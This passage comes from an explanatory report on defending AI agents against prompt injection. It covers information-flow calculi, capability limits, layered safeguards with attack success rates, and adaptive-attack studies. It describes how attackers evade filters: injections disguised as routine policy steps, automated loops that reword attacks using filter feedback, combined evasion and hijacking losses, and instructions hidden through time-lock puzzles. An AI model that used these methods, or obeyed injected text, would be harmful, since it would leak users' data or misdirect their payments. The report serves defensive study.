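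Strict rules about tool-call arguments can also let information leak. A monitor might allow the agent to fetch only one harmless web address. An injection could still make the agent fetch that address only when a secret has a certain value, so an attacker who sees whether the request was sent learns something about the secret.

### Noninterference for agents that write programs

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) seek the stricter guarantee that Dongol sets aside. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for agents. Its programs can hold conversations with a language model, run code that the model writes, and label every value.

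The LLMbda language handles cases that other label systems miss. Garby and colleagues give an example from CaMeL in which a program sets a public flag and then clears it if a bank balance is low. CaMeL changes the flag's label only when the program takes that branch. If the balance is high, the flag keeps its public label, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. LLMbda stops a program from changing public data inside a branch that depends on a secret.

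In LLMbda, noninterference covers trust as well as secrecy. If two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the trusted parts of their results should be the same. Language models choose words partly at random, so Garby and colleagues compare the probabilities of different results. They also allow an input to affect whether a run finishes, since a security check may stop it. Their theorem implies the following limit:

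Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2

Here Δ is the statistical distance, from 0 to 1, between the two sets of probabilities, counting only results that the untrusted input should not affect. The probabilities that the first and second runs fail to finish are d₁ and d₂. If both runs always finish, Δ is zero, so the untrusted input has no influence on those results.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including those the model writes during a run. The researchers checked the theorem with the proof checker Lean and also wrote the software that runs the agent in Lean. Their proofs therefore apply to the program that actually calls the language model, whereas many security proofs apply only to a simplified description of the program.

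Some tasks need untrusted data to affect an important action, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. LLMbda has a command, "endorse", that marks such data as trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsing data cannot release secrets. But endorsement removes the protection against false data, and a careless planner could endorse too much.

Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the replaced payment file, an attack that CaMeL's threat model excludes. If the agent is not allowed to endorse data, the monitor blocks this attack but also blocks genuine payments from files.

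With GPT-5.2 and no attacks, LLMbda's agent completed 36 of 48 runs, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies and 32 without them. The comparison slightly favours LLMbda because its agent enforced only some of CaMeL's policies. The 48 runs cover 16 different tasks, so each result has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points.

### Removing a capability altogether

The simplest controls require no labels or proofs. Willison (2026) calls the combination of three capabilities in an agent the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, reading untrusted content, and sending information out. An attacker can steal data from such an agent by planting an instruction in the content. Removing any one of the capabilities prevents the theft, and Willison considers sending information out by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

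The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't cover an agent that sends money to the wrong account. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, is broader. It says an agent should have at most two of these in one session: untrusted inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as human approval. The invoice assistant has all three, so an employee would have to approve its payments.

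An agent that follows the rule can still do harm. For example, one without access to private data could read a hostile web page and then delete a shared file or post something false.

OpenAI offers a control of this kind as a setting in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode in February for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The setting acts like a fence that is in place before the conversation starts. It disables or limits these features:

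- live web access, leaving only saved copies of pages
- images in responses
- Deep Research, including shopping research
- Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user
- network access from Canvas, its editor for documents and code
- live connections to other services
- file downloads

Lockdown Mode stops browsing from sending live requests outside OpenAI's network, which is meant to keep private data from leaking in a web address. Workplace account administrators can still allow particular apps and actions, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

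OpenAI says most users do not need the setting and intends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams. Willison welcomes it because it does not rely on an AI system to recognise attacks, but he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

Lockdown Mode does not stop ChatGPT from reading injections. OpenAI warns on its help page, which Willison quotes, that an injection in a saved web page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. An injection in an invoice could therefore lead ChatGPT to give an employee the wrong account number, and the employee might then send the payment there.

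## The case for combining layers

Each defence leaves the company open to some attacks. Advocates of layering therefore use several together, so that each reduces the risk the others leave.

Advocates of combining layers start from the view that nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader replied that the paper behind the impossibility claim is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might avoid the problem. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre reasons similarly to Schneier when he advises designers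 to limit what a confused model can do.

Suppose the company's assistant has a model trained to resist injections, a filter on incoming email, a rule that payments go only to registered accounts, and a requirement that an employee confirm large payments. An instruction to pay an unregistered account might get past the filter and the model, but the rule would block the payment. The rule would also block payment of a forged invoice that lists an unregistered account but contains no instruction for the filter to find. If an email inflates the amount owed to a real supplier, the company depends on the employee to notice the error. If an injection adds an advertisement to a reply, the payment controls don't apply, so the company depends on the filter and the model's training.

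Monitoring may not stop the first fraudulent payment, but it can reveal that someone keeps trying, and the company can then block the sender.

Combining layers helps partly by covering attacks that other layers can't detect, and partly by providing a second chance to stop the same attack. Developers' published tests mostly measure the second benefit.

### What the large developers use

*Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models by planting injections in simulated web pages and rewarding the model when it identifies them and refuses to comply. Classifiers also scan all untrusted content that enters the prompt, and adjust Claude's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic also employs people to attack its browser agent, because they consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do.

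Most of Anthropic's agent products also use probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations, much as PIShield does. A setting called auto mode combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The probes check incoming data and the classifier checks outgoing actions, so Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat each independently. In August, as Willison reported, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans of Claude Code, its programming agent.

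Unlike a runtime monitor, the classifier makes a learned judgement about each tool call. Auto mode therefore combines two filters, and both have to be right in cases that nobody has tested.

Microsoft combines several kinds of defence. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists hardened system prompts, spotlighting, FIDES and a detection service called Prompt Shields. FIDES can block a tool call even if the others fail.

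OpenAI offers Lockdown Mode to users at higher risk and relies on extensive human testing. VentureBeat reports that more than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours attacking GPT-5. Its February comparison found that OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 but no results for repeated attempts, and that Google had described Gemini 3 as more resistant than its earlier models without giving absolute rates. Anthropic had published attack success rates by type of agent, by number of attempts, and with and without safeguards. Most of the detailed evidence on layering therefore comes from a company testing its own products.

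### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic publishes these results in system cards, the documents that accompany its models. The table shows the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded, first against the model alone and then with safeguards added. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the share of successful attacks that remained with safeguards.

| Model and type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Model alone | With safeguards | Share remaining |
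|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 10 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Opus 5, browser | 10 | 3.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 32% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are with extended thinking, which means the models reason at length before acting. The safeguards for Opus 5 are auto mode in the browser and probes in coding.

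The browser results are the best evidence for layering. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. It also tested Mythos 5, another of its models. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded, but none did with auto mode on. Auto mode therefore stopped several hundred attacks that had succeeded without it. Sonnet 5, a smaller model, had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 without safeguards, at 0.93%, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to hijack.

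An extra layer doesn't always help this much. In late 2025, Anthropic compared two sets of safeguards for its browser extension. The older set cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only slightly, from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the newer one cut it to 1.4%.

The absence of successful attacks against Opus 5 is also limited evidence. Professional attackers developed the browser attacks against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on newer ones. Nobody in that test was adapting an attack to Opus 5 with auto mode. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of what attackers might do, zero successes would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of environments.

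An earlier test with no successful attacks shows how much such results depend on the attacker. In February, VentureBeat reported that a coding agent running Opus 4.6 had resisted every attack by Shade, an automated tool made by the security company Gray Swan, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic later said that Shade could not find successful attacks against its latest models, so the two companies trained a stronger version on Opus 4.6 and older models. That version succeeded in 2.34% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.7, and at least once in 60% of the scenarios.

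### Comparisons with other developers' models

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people attack many companies' models, and it collects the attacks that work on several models. Its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, built with the UK AI Security Institute and others, tests coding, tool use and computer use. The version that Anthropic used in July had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Muse Spark, which was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

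By September the benchmark had 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, and Opus 5's rate had risen to 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 1.0% for that model, and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without safeguards designed for prompt injection, while the other models may have had some, so the comparison doesn't favour Anthropic on that point. It shows that training alone can make a large difference, at least against existing attacks.

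Fable 5.1 did much worse against Shade in coding, where 9.26% of attempts succeeded without probes and 2.05% with them. One possible reason is another safeguard. When a classifier flags a request as possibly involving cyberattacks or biological weapons, Anthropic's system passes it to the older Opus 4.8, which is easier to hijack. The September tests were the first to include this switch, which may explain much of the rise in Opus 5's attack success rate in coding, from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September, while Sonnet 5's stayed at about 0.3%.

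In the benchmark, by contrast, the two models obeyed injections at about the same rate. Fable 5.1 obeyed four in 5,471 runs when it handled the request itself, and Opus 4.8 obeyed one in 1,653 when it took over. The coding results are still a reason to test a complete system, because a safeguard against one danger may weaken the defence against another.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n attempts succeeds at least once with probability

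1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares this prediction with the reported rates. The first two rows use figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* for an older Gray Swan benchmark, whose full version also includes direct injections and jailbreaks. All the results are from tests without safeguards against prompt injection.

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Reported |
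|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, July benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10% |
| Opus 5, coding (July) | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

The reported rates are all lower than the predictions, and the gap is large after many attempts. This is because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If a model resists an attack on one task for a reason that also applies to the next hundred variations, those variations add little to the attacker's chances.

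However, a low average success rate can hide a serious weakness. Anthropic tested Opus 5 as a computer-use agent in 14 scenarios, with 200 attack attempts in each. Only about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, but all of those were in one scenario. The success rate there was therefore about 7.5%, which would give an attacker a 54% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. With the average rate, the formula gives only 5%. A company would be in far more danger than this if it used its assistant in a similar way to the vulnerable scenario, and in less danger if its use was closer to the other 13.

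The formula also leaves out what an attacker learns from failures. An attacker who can see why an attempt failed may improve the next one, so the chance of success could rise over time.

Anthropic argues that its tests are harsh because the attacker trains on the test scenarios and gets many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and every extra attempt increases the chance that someone notices. Monitoring could limit the number of attempts. On the older benchmark, stopping an attacker after ten attempts instead of a hundred would have cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 63% to 33.6%. But monitoring by one company would do little against an attacker who sends a single email to a thousand companies, since each would receive only one attempt.

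### Layers that fail together

Suppose a filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model obeys 5% of attacks when there is no filter. An attack succeeds only if the filter misses it and the model then obeys it:

P(success) = P(filter misses) × P(model obeys, given that the filter missed)

Out of 1,000 attacks, the filter misses 100, and the model would obey 50 without the filter. If the two failures are independent, the model obeys 5% of the 100 attacks that get through, so five succeed, or 0.5% of the total. But if the filter misses all 50 attacks that the model would obey, all 50 succeed, and the success rate is 5%, the same as without the filter.

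Even the 5% limit applies only to that collection of attacks. An attacker who discovers which 50 get past both layers can send only those, and might succeed nearly every time.

A filter may pass an injected instruction that reads like ordinary business, and the model may then follow it. Putting one filter on incoming text and another on outgoing actions, as auto mode does, makes it less likely that both will miss the same attack, but doesn't rule it out. Both could allow a payment to a new account if the email requesting it gives a plausible explanation. Researchers have also bypassed stacked detectors by attacking them together.

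In Anthropic's results, the benefit of a second layer varied widely between settings. Of the attacks that had already succeeded against Opus 4.8, the safeguards let through an estimated 2% in the browser and 72% in computer use (last column of the safeguards table).

The safeguards also helped less against persistent attackers. Given 200 attempts, attackers succeeded at least once in seven of the 14 computer-use scenarios without safeguards and in eight with them. Anthropic attributes the difference to one lucky attempt, but the results still show no improvement. In the same comparison for coding, with Opus 5 in July, attackers succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios without safeguards and in four with them.

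Opus 5.5, released in September, has a weakness that could affect several layers at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every prompt injection test. But the *System Card* adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies these as instructions in text that users paste in themselves. Anthropic says its probes inspect tool results, so they might not check pasted text, and a monitor that treats the user's request as trusted would accept it.

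A fixed rule is less likely than a second filter to share a weakness with the first. An attacker whose sentence fools both the filter and the model still has to solve a separate problem, such as getting a false account into the supplier register. A company with one filter would probably gain more by adding such a rule than by adding another filter.

Each additional layer can also block legitimate work. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless emails will together block up to 2%. Anthropic accepted some extra risk to limit this problem. With safeguards, 2.09% of coding attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, compared with 0.43% against Opus 4.7, but the company considered the newer model a better compromise between security and false positives.

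### Auto mode and an outside researcher

By the summer, Anthropic's staff were very confident in auto mode. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that they had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that almost everyone at the company used it. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic commissioned an outside evaluation, which found no successful injections against Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times.

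On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an attacker could still compromise Claude Code running Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of every five runs, depending on the configuration.

Rehberger warned that these samples were too small to give a general success rate. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%. The commissioned evaluation measured how auto mode handled a particular set of attacks, while Rehberger was looking for one that worked, so the two results don't contradict each other. Rehberger's result matters more to a company deciding what its agent may do, because a real attacker also needs only one attack that works.

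The layers did not always work well together. Willison (2026) notes that in a few cases the agent tried to stop the harmful code and auto mode blocked the attempt.

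## Whether filters hold against attackers who adapt

An attacker whose invoice email fails can reword it and try again. Most published results for filters come from fixed attacks, so they can't show how well a filter works against attackers who adapt.

### What a static benchmark measures

A static benchmark, with its fixed list of attacks, gives an average. If s(a) is the chance that attack a succeeds, the result for a list A is:

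static rate = (1/|A|) × Σ s(a), summed over the attacks in A

Attackers can send any text they can think of, not just those on the list, and need only one that works. The company's exposure is therefore closer to the highest s(a) among all the texts an attacker could find, which can be near 1 even when the average over the list is zero.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard fixed attack from AgentDojo never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place. When the researchers used a program that revised the wording after each failure, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A filter that let everything through would have seemed to protect GPT-5 Mini perfectly if tested only on the fixed attack.

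Developers train filters on published attacks, so a filter may learn the wording of those attacks and still miss a new one. Nasr and colleagues see a parallel in work on image classifiers, where researchers regularly broke published defences with variations on simple, known attacks.

A test can prove that a defence is broken, but not that it is secure. Even if an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power fails every time, a better attacker may still succeed.

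### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published their study in October 2025. They attacked twelve defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. Each attack repeats a loop: propose some texts, score how well they work, keep the best and use them to propose better ones. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

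- **Gradient attacks** use a model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change, so they need access to its weights.
- **Reinforcement learning attacks** train a language model to write injections by rewarding it for the ones that work. For each case, the model had 32 sessions of five tries, and it saw the response to each try before making the next.
- **Search attacks** use a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, to rewrite the most promising texts in a growing collection. A second model scores each attempt from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 attempts.
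- **Human attacks** came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People wrote injections by hand and watched how the agent responded.

The researchers tested each defence only with the attacks they expected to work best against it, usually on the benchmark its developers had used. The rates below are therefore a poor guide to which defence is strongest.

| Kind of defence | Defence | Automated attack | Success rate |
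|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | search | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | search | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | search | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | search | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | search | 94% |
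| Filter | Model Armor | search | 90% |
| Filter | PIGuard | search | 71% |
| Hidden test | DataSentinel | reinforcement learning | over 80% |
| Hidden test | MELON | search | 95% |

RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against jailbreaks, and the other ten defences target prompt injection. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

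The prompting defences made no noticeable difference to which types of attack worked. However, Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as using delimiters, the form its developers advise against, so their result may not apply to datamarking or encoding.

Among the trained models, Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% under AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% under the search attack. Attacks on StruQ often worked by imitating the developer's instructions.

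### How the filters failed

Nasr and colleagues tested the four filters on 80 AgentDojo cases. They left out the banking environment because they considered it less realistic for current agents. The search attack had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which showed when a new wording looked less suspicious to the filter.

Many successful injections presented the attacker's request as a routine step, such as one that company policy required before the agent could finish the task. They contained no obvious attempt to override the user. A filter strict enough to block such text would also block a lot of ordinary business email.

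PIGuard did best. With it in place, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the figure in the table, and 49% to 64% of the time with three other models. Without a filter, the attack succeeded 75% to 100% of the time against the same four models, so PIGuard stopped roughly a third of the attacks that would have worked.

But PIGuard also blocked legitimate work, cutting the share of user tasks that the agent completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% to 39%. The researchers doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks if its owner tuned it to raise an acceptable number of false alarms. PromptGuard barely affected how many tasks the agent completed, but it stopped few attacks.

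DataSentinel and MELON rely on a test the attacker doesn't know about. DataSentinel checks whether a text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attacks that beat DataSentinel redefined the user's task without openly replacing it, so the model could still repeat the key.

MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls. The search attack succeeded in 76% of cases against an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, even without any information about MELON. Once the attacking model had a description of the defence, it wrote injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

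Nasr and colleagues also got past several filters used together. They still consider filters useful as part of a larger defence, because filters are easy to install and they block some unsophisticated attacks.

They did not test CaMeL or similar designs. In most of their cases an injection could not have changed the plan, so the attack was certain to fail.

### People and programs as attackers

The researchers compared the search attack with the competition's participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The best participant who tried every combination succeeded in 75%.

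Most individual submissions failed. Against agents protected by MELON, for example, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions worked, depending on the model. The participants varied greatly in skill and did not know which defence they faced. A low average success rate gives a company little protection if somebody eventually finds a text that works and uses it repeatedly.

The automated attackers had advantages that a real attacker may lack. Someone who emails a company rarely sees the confidence score from the company's filter or the agent's response. But an attacker can buy the same assistant to practise on, and needs few attempts. When the search attack succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took 13 attempts without a defence and 46 with PIGuard.

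### Weak tests and misleading scores

Five months earlier, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar problems. The developers of StruQ and SecAlign had mainly tested whether an injection could make the model print one particular word, but a model may learn to resist that instruction and still obey other injected ones.

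Jia and colleagues used a wider range of tasks for both the user and the attacker. One set covered seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and another used multiple-choice exam questions. They ran a standard gradient attack, then a version adapted to imitate the reserved tokens that both defences use. The table gives the model's average score on the attacker's task, from 0 to 1.

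| Model | Standard attack, language tasks | Adapted attack, language tasks | Standard attack, exam questions | Adapted attack, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With StruQ | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| With SecAlign | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

In the developers' tests, the scores under a gradient attack had been 0.04 for StruQ and zero for SecAlign. The new tests used only 50 language cases and 25 exam cases because gradient attacks are slow, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Both defences also made the model worse at ordinary work, with its score on the language tasks falling from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

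GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI trained on its instruction hierarchy, did badly even against a fixed attack from earlier research. It did the attacker's tasks about as well as the users' tasks, scoring 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks in the two sets and 0.71 and 0.73 on the users' tasks.

Jia and colleagues also object to the common practice of scoring filters by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a filter gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean text. A filter can rank every attack above every clean text, for a perfect AUC of 1, and still miss attacks or flag clean text because its alarm threshold is set too high or too low.

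Attention Tracker, a filter that detects when a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, had an AUC of 1 on the exam questions but missed 69% of attacks. Meta's first version of PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on the language tasks but flagged 89% of clean texts.

To attack Attention Tracker adaptively, the researchers looked for a text that would both escape detection and control the model. Their program adjusted the tokens to reduce a combined loss:

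total loss = evasion loss + α × hijacking loss

The first term is low when the filter classifies the text as clean, the second is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and α sets the balance between them. Against this attack, Attention Tracker missed up to 96% of attacks in the language cases and all of them in the exam cases. Every text that escaped detection also made the model do what the attacker wanted. The attack required the model's weights, and the model had only 1.5 billion parameters.

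### A theorem about fast filters

None of these results rules out that a better filter would have worked. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models no fast filter can work, however well its developers train it. Their theorem is about harmful prompts in general, but an injection filter has a similar job, because it must recognise dangerous text before the model acts on it.

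The theorem applies to any program G that can write a great many different innocent prompts. For every such G, there is a program G′ that writes harmful prompts about as quickly, and a language model M′ that obeys them. No filter that runs significantly faster than M′ can distinguish the prompts of G′ from those of G, so any such filter blocks the innocent prompts just as often as the harmful ones.

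The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working at once. Ball and colleagues use a design that Ronald Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. Its solution is

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n, and n is the product of two secret prime numbers, p and q. Without p and q, the only known practical way to find the answer is to square r, take the remainder, and repeat this t times in sequence. Whoever created the puzzle knows p and q and can use a smaller exponent:

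e = 2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1), and the solution is r^e mod n

If p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, then n is 77. Dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. Someone without the shortcut would need ten squarings. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can feasibly recover them from n, and the puzzle's creator can make t large enough to keep a computer busy for as long as they want.

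The proof then hides an instruction inside an innocent-looking prompt:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution as the key. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random bits.
2. A program that writes prompts makes random choices between likely next words. The attacker runs the innocent program G but uses the bits from step 1 to make those choices. The result reads like any other prompt from G.
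3. The model M′ works out which choices produced the prompt and so recovers the bits. It solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.
4. A filter that could recognise these prompts would be able to distinguish the hidden bits from random ones. It doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so this would contradict the assumption.

The innocent program must be able to write many different prompts because otherwise it would make too few choices to hide a message.

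M′ is an artificial model designed to look for hidden puzzles, which an ordinary assistant doesn't do when it reads email. The theorem therefore rules out a method of building fast filters that would work for every model, but a fast filter might still protect a particular one. Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that first looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum contracts in 2016. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues later exploited the same gap in computing power to get jailbreaks past the filters of several commercial chatbots.

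### Filters as strong as the model

A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too, so the main theorem doesn't cover it. Ball and colleagues see little point in such a filter, because an owner who trusts a filter as capable as the model could use it in place of the model.

This objection is weaker for prompt injection. The company trusts its model but not the email, so it could reasonably pay for a second copy of the model to inspect what the first one reads. PromptArmor works roughly this way.

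The researchers prove other results that cover powerful filters, but under different conditions. If the model secretly cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a key, even a filter that can do far more computation than the model may fail. They also show that a filter on a model's output can fail when the harm in that output is hard to recognise. A payment to an account outside the supplier register is easy to recognise, so that result doesn't apply to it. Under another theorem, a hidden instruction can survive a filter that rewrites prompts if a watermark in the text could survive the same changes.

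Theory therefore doesn't rule out a strong filter, but the tests so far are discouraging. Wang and colleagues, who developed DataFilter, included PromptArmor in a comparison under a search attack like the one Nasr and colleagues used. They chose GPT-4.1 as PromptArmor's judge, and 93% of the attacks still succeeded.

### Tests in which filters did better

DataFilter's developers first tested it against handwritten adaptive attacks, which addressed the filter directly and were meant to make it treat the injection as clean. On AgentDojo, the filter cut attack success from 15.7% to zero. On a set of ordinary instruction-following tasks, it cut attack success from 72.2% to 1.0% for GPT-4o and from 77.6% to 0.3% for a small Llama model.

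These attackers knew about the defence but used only a few templates and did not revise them after failures. A revised version of the paper adds the search attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and keeps improving the injections. DataFilter did better than the four other defences compared, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time against it, compared with 100% with no defence. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker with this much knowledge unrealistic, though useful as a worst case.

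Injections often got through by appearing to be a necessary step in the user's task, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. DataFilter made a similar mistake with one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. The user asked the agent to pay a bill in which an attacker had put instructions for a large transfer, and the filter left the instructions in because they fitted the request.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version that didn't see the user's request. It stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo, but by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including text the user needed.

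PIShield, which reads a model's activations, has a better record so far. Zou and colleagues gave their attacker complete access to the filter and the models, and used a gradient attack with the same two aims as the one that beat Attention Tracker. In tests on 100 examples from each of four datasets, PIShield missed 2% of the attacks in one dataset and none in the others. They suggest that the two aims conflict, because changes that make a model obey a text also make the text easier to detect in the model's activations.

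That explanation is plausible, but the test is weaker than the attacker's access suggests. The program made only 100 rounds of changes, while the standard version of this attack uses 500. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend the other three kinds, none of which Zou and colleagues tried. Attack success rates were at most 1% in one DataFilter test and 83% in the other, so a good result against one adaptive attacker is weak evidence of how a filter will perform against another.

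### Revising attacks from real websites

Chen and colleagues built an adaptive attacker called BrowseSafe-Adapt for their BrowseSafe++ benchmark. It starts with one of the benchmark's injections, most of which come from real websites, and runs an agent on the page. If the attack fails, one model reviews the agent's actions to find out why, and another rewrites the injection. The attacker keeps a record of different strategies so that it doesn't get stuck on one, and it has up to 64 attempts.

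The researchers ran it on 1,024 tasks against seven agents with no separate filter. The last column covers goals that required the agent to change something, such as a file, rather than just give a false answer.

| Agent's model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
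| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

All seven agents look safe when tested with the original injections. Before revision, the injections succeeded at almost the same rate against Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5, but afterwards the two rates were 30 percentage points apart.

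The results also show that a model's own resistance can matter a great deal. Even with 64 attempts and detailed feedback on each failure, the attacker rarely got Sonnet 5 to change anything. Few real attackers would get that much feedback. But the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven agents on 28% of the tasks, so switching models would not have protected a company whose work resembled those tasks.

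### An output check that leaked nothing

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. The attacker acted as a user trying to get a chatbot to reveal three secrets in its system prompt, so the attacks were direct injections. Both the chatbot and the attacker used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters turned off.

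In each round, the attacker sent ten prompts, rewrote the five most successful and also tried new strategies. Each response received a leak score from 0 to 1, with 0.3 for each secret leaked and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name and for phrases from its instructions. The table shows when the attacker first reached 0.9, the score for all three secrets.

| Defence | Round in which the score reached 0.9 |
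|---|---|
| None | by round 9 |
| Filter on the user's input | 39 |
| Instructions not to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Check on the output | never, in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | never, in 500 rounds |

The input filter combined a list of suspicious patterns with a judge that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model it protected, yet it was the first defence to fail. The order in which the defences failed may be partly due to chance, since the researchers ran this long test only once for most of them.

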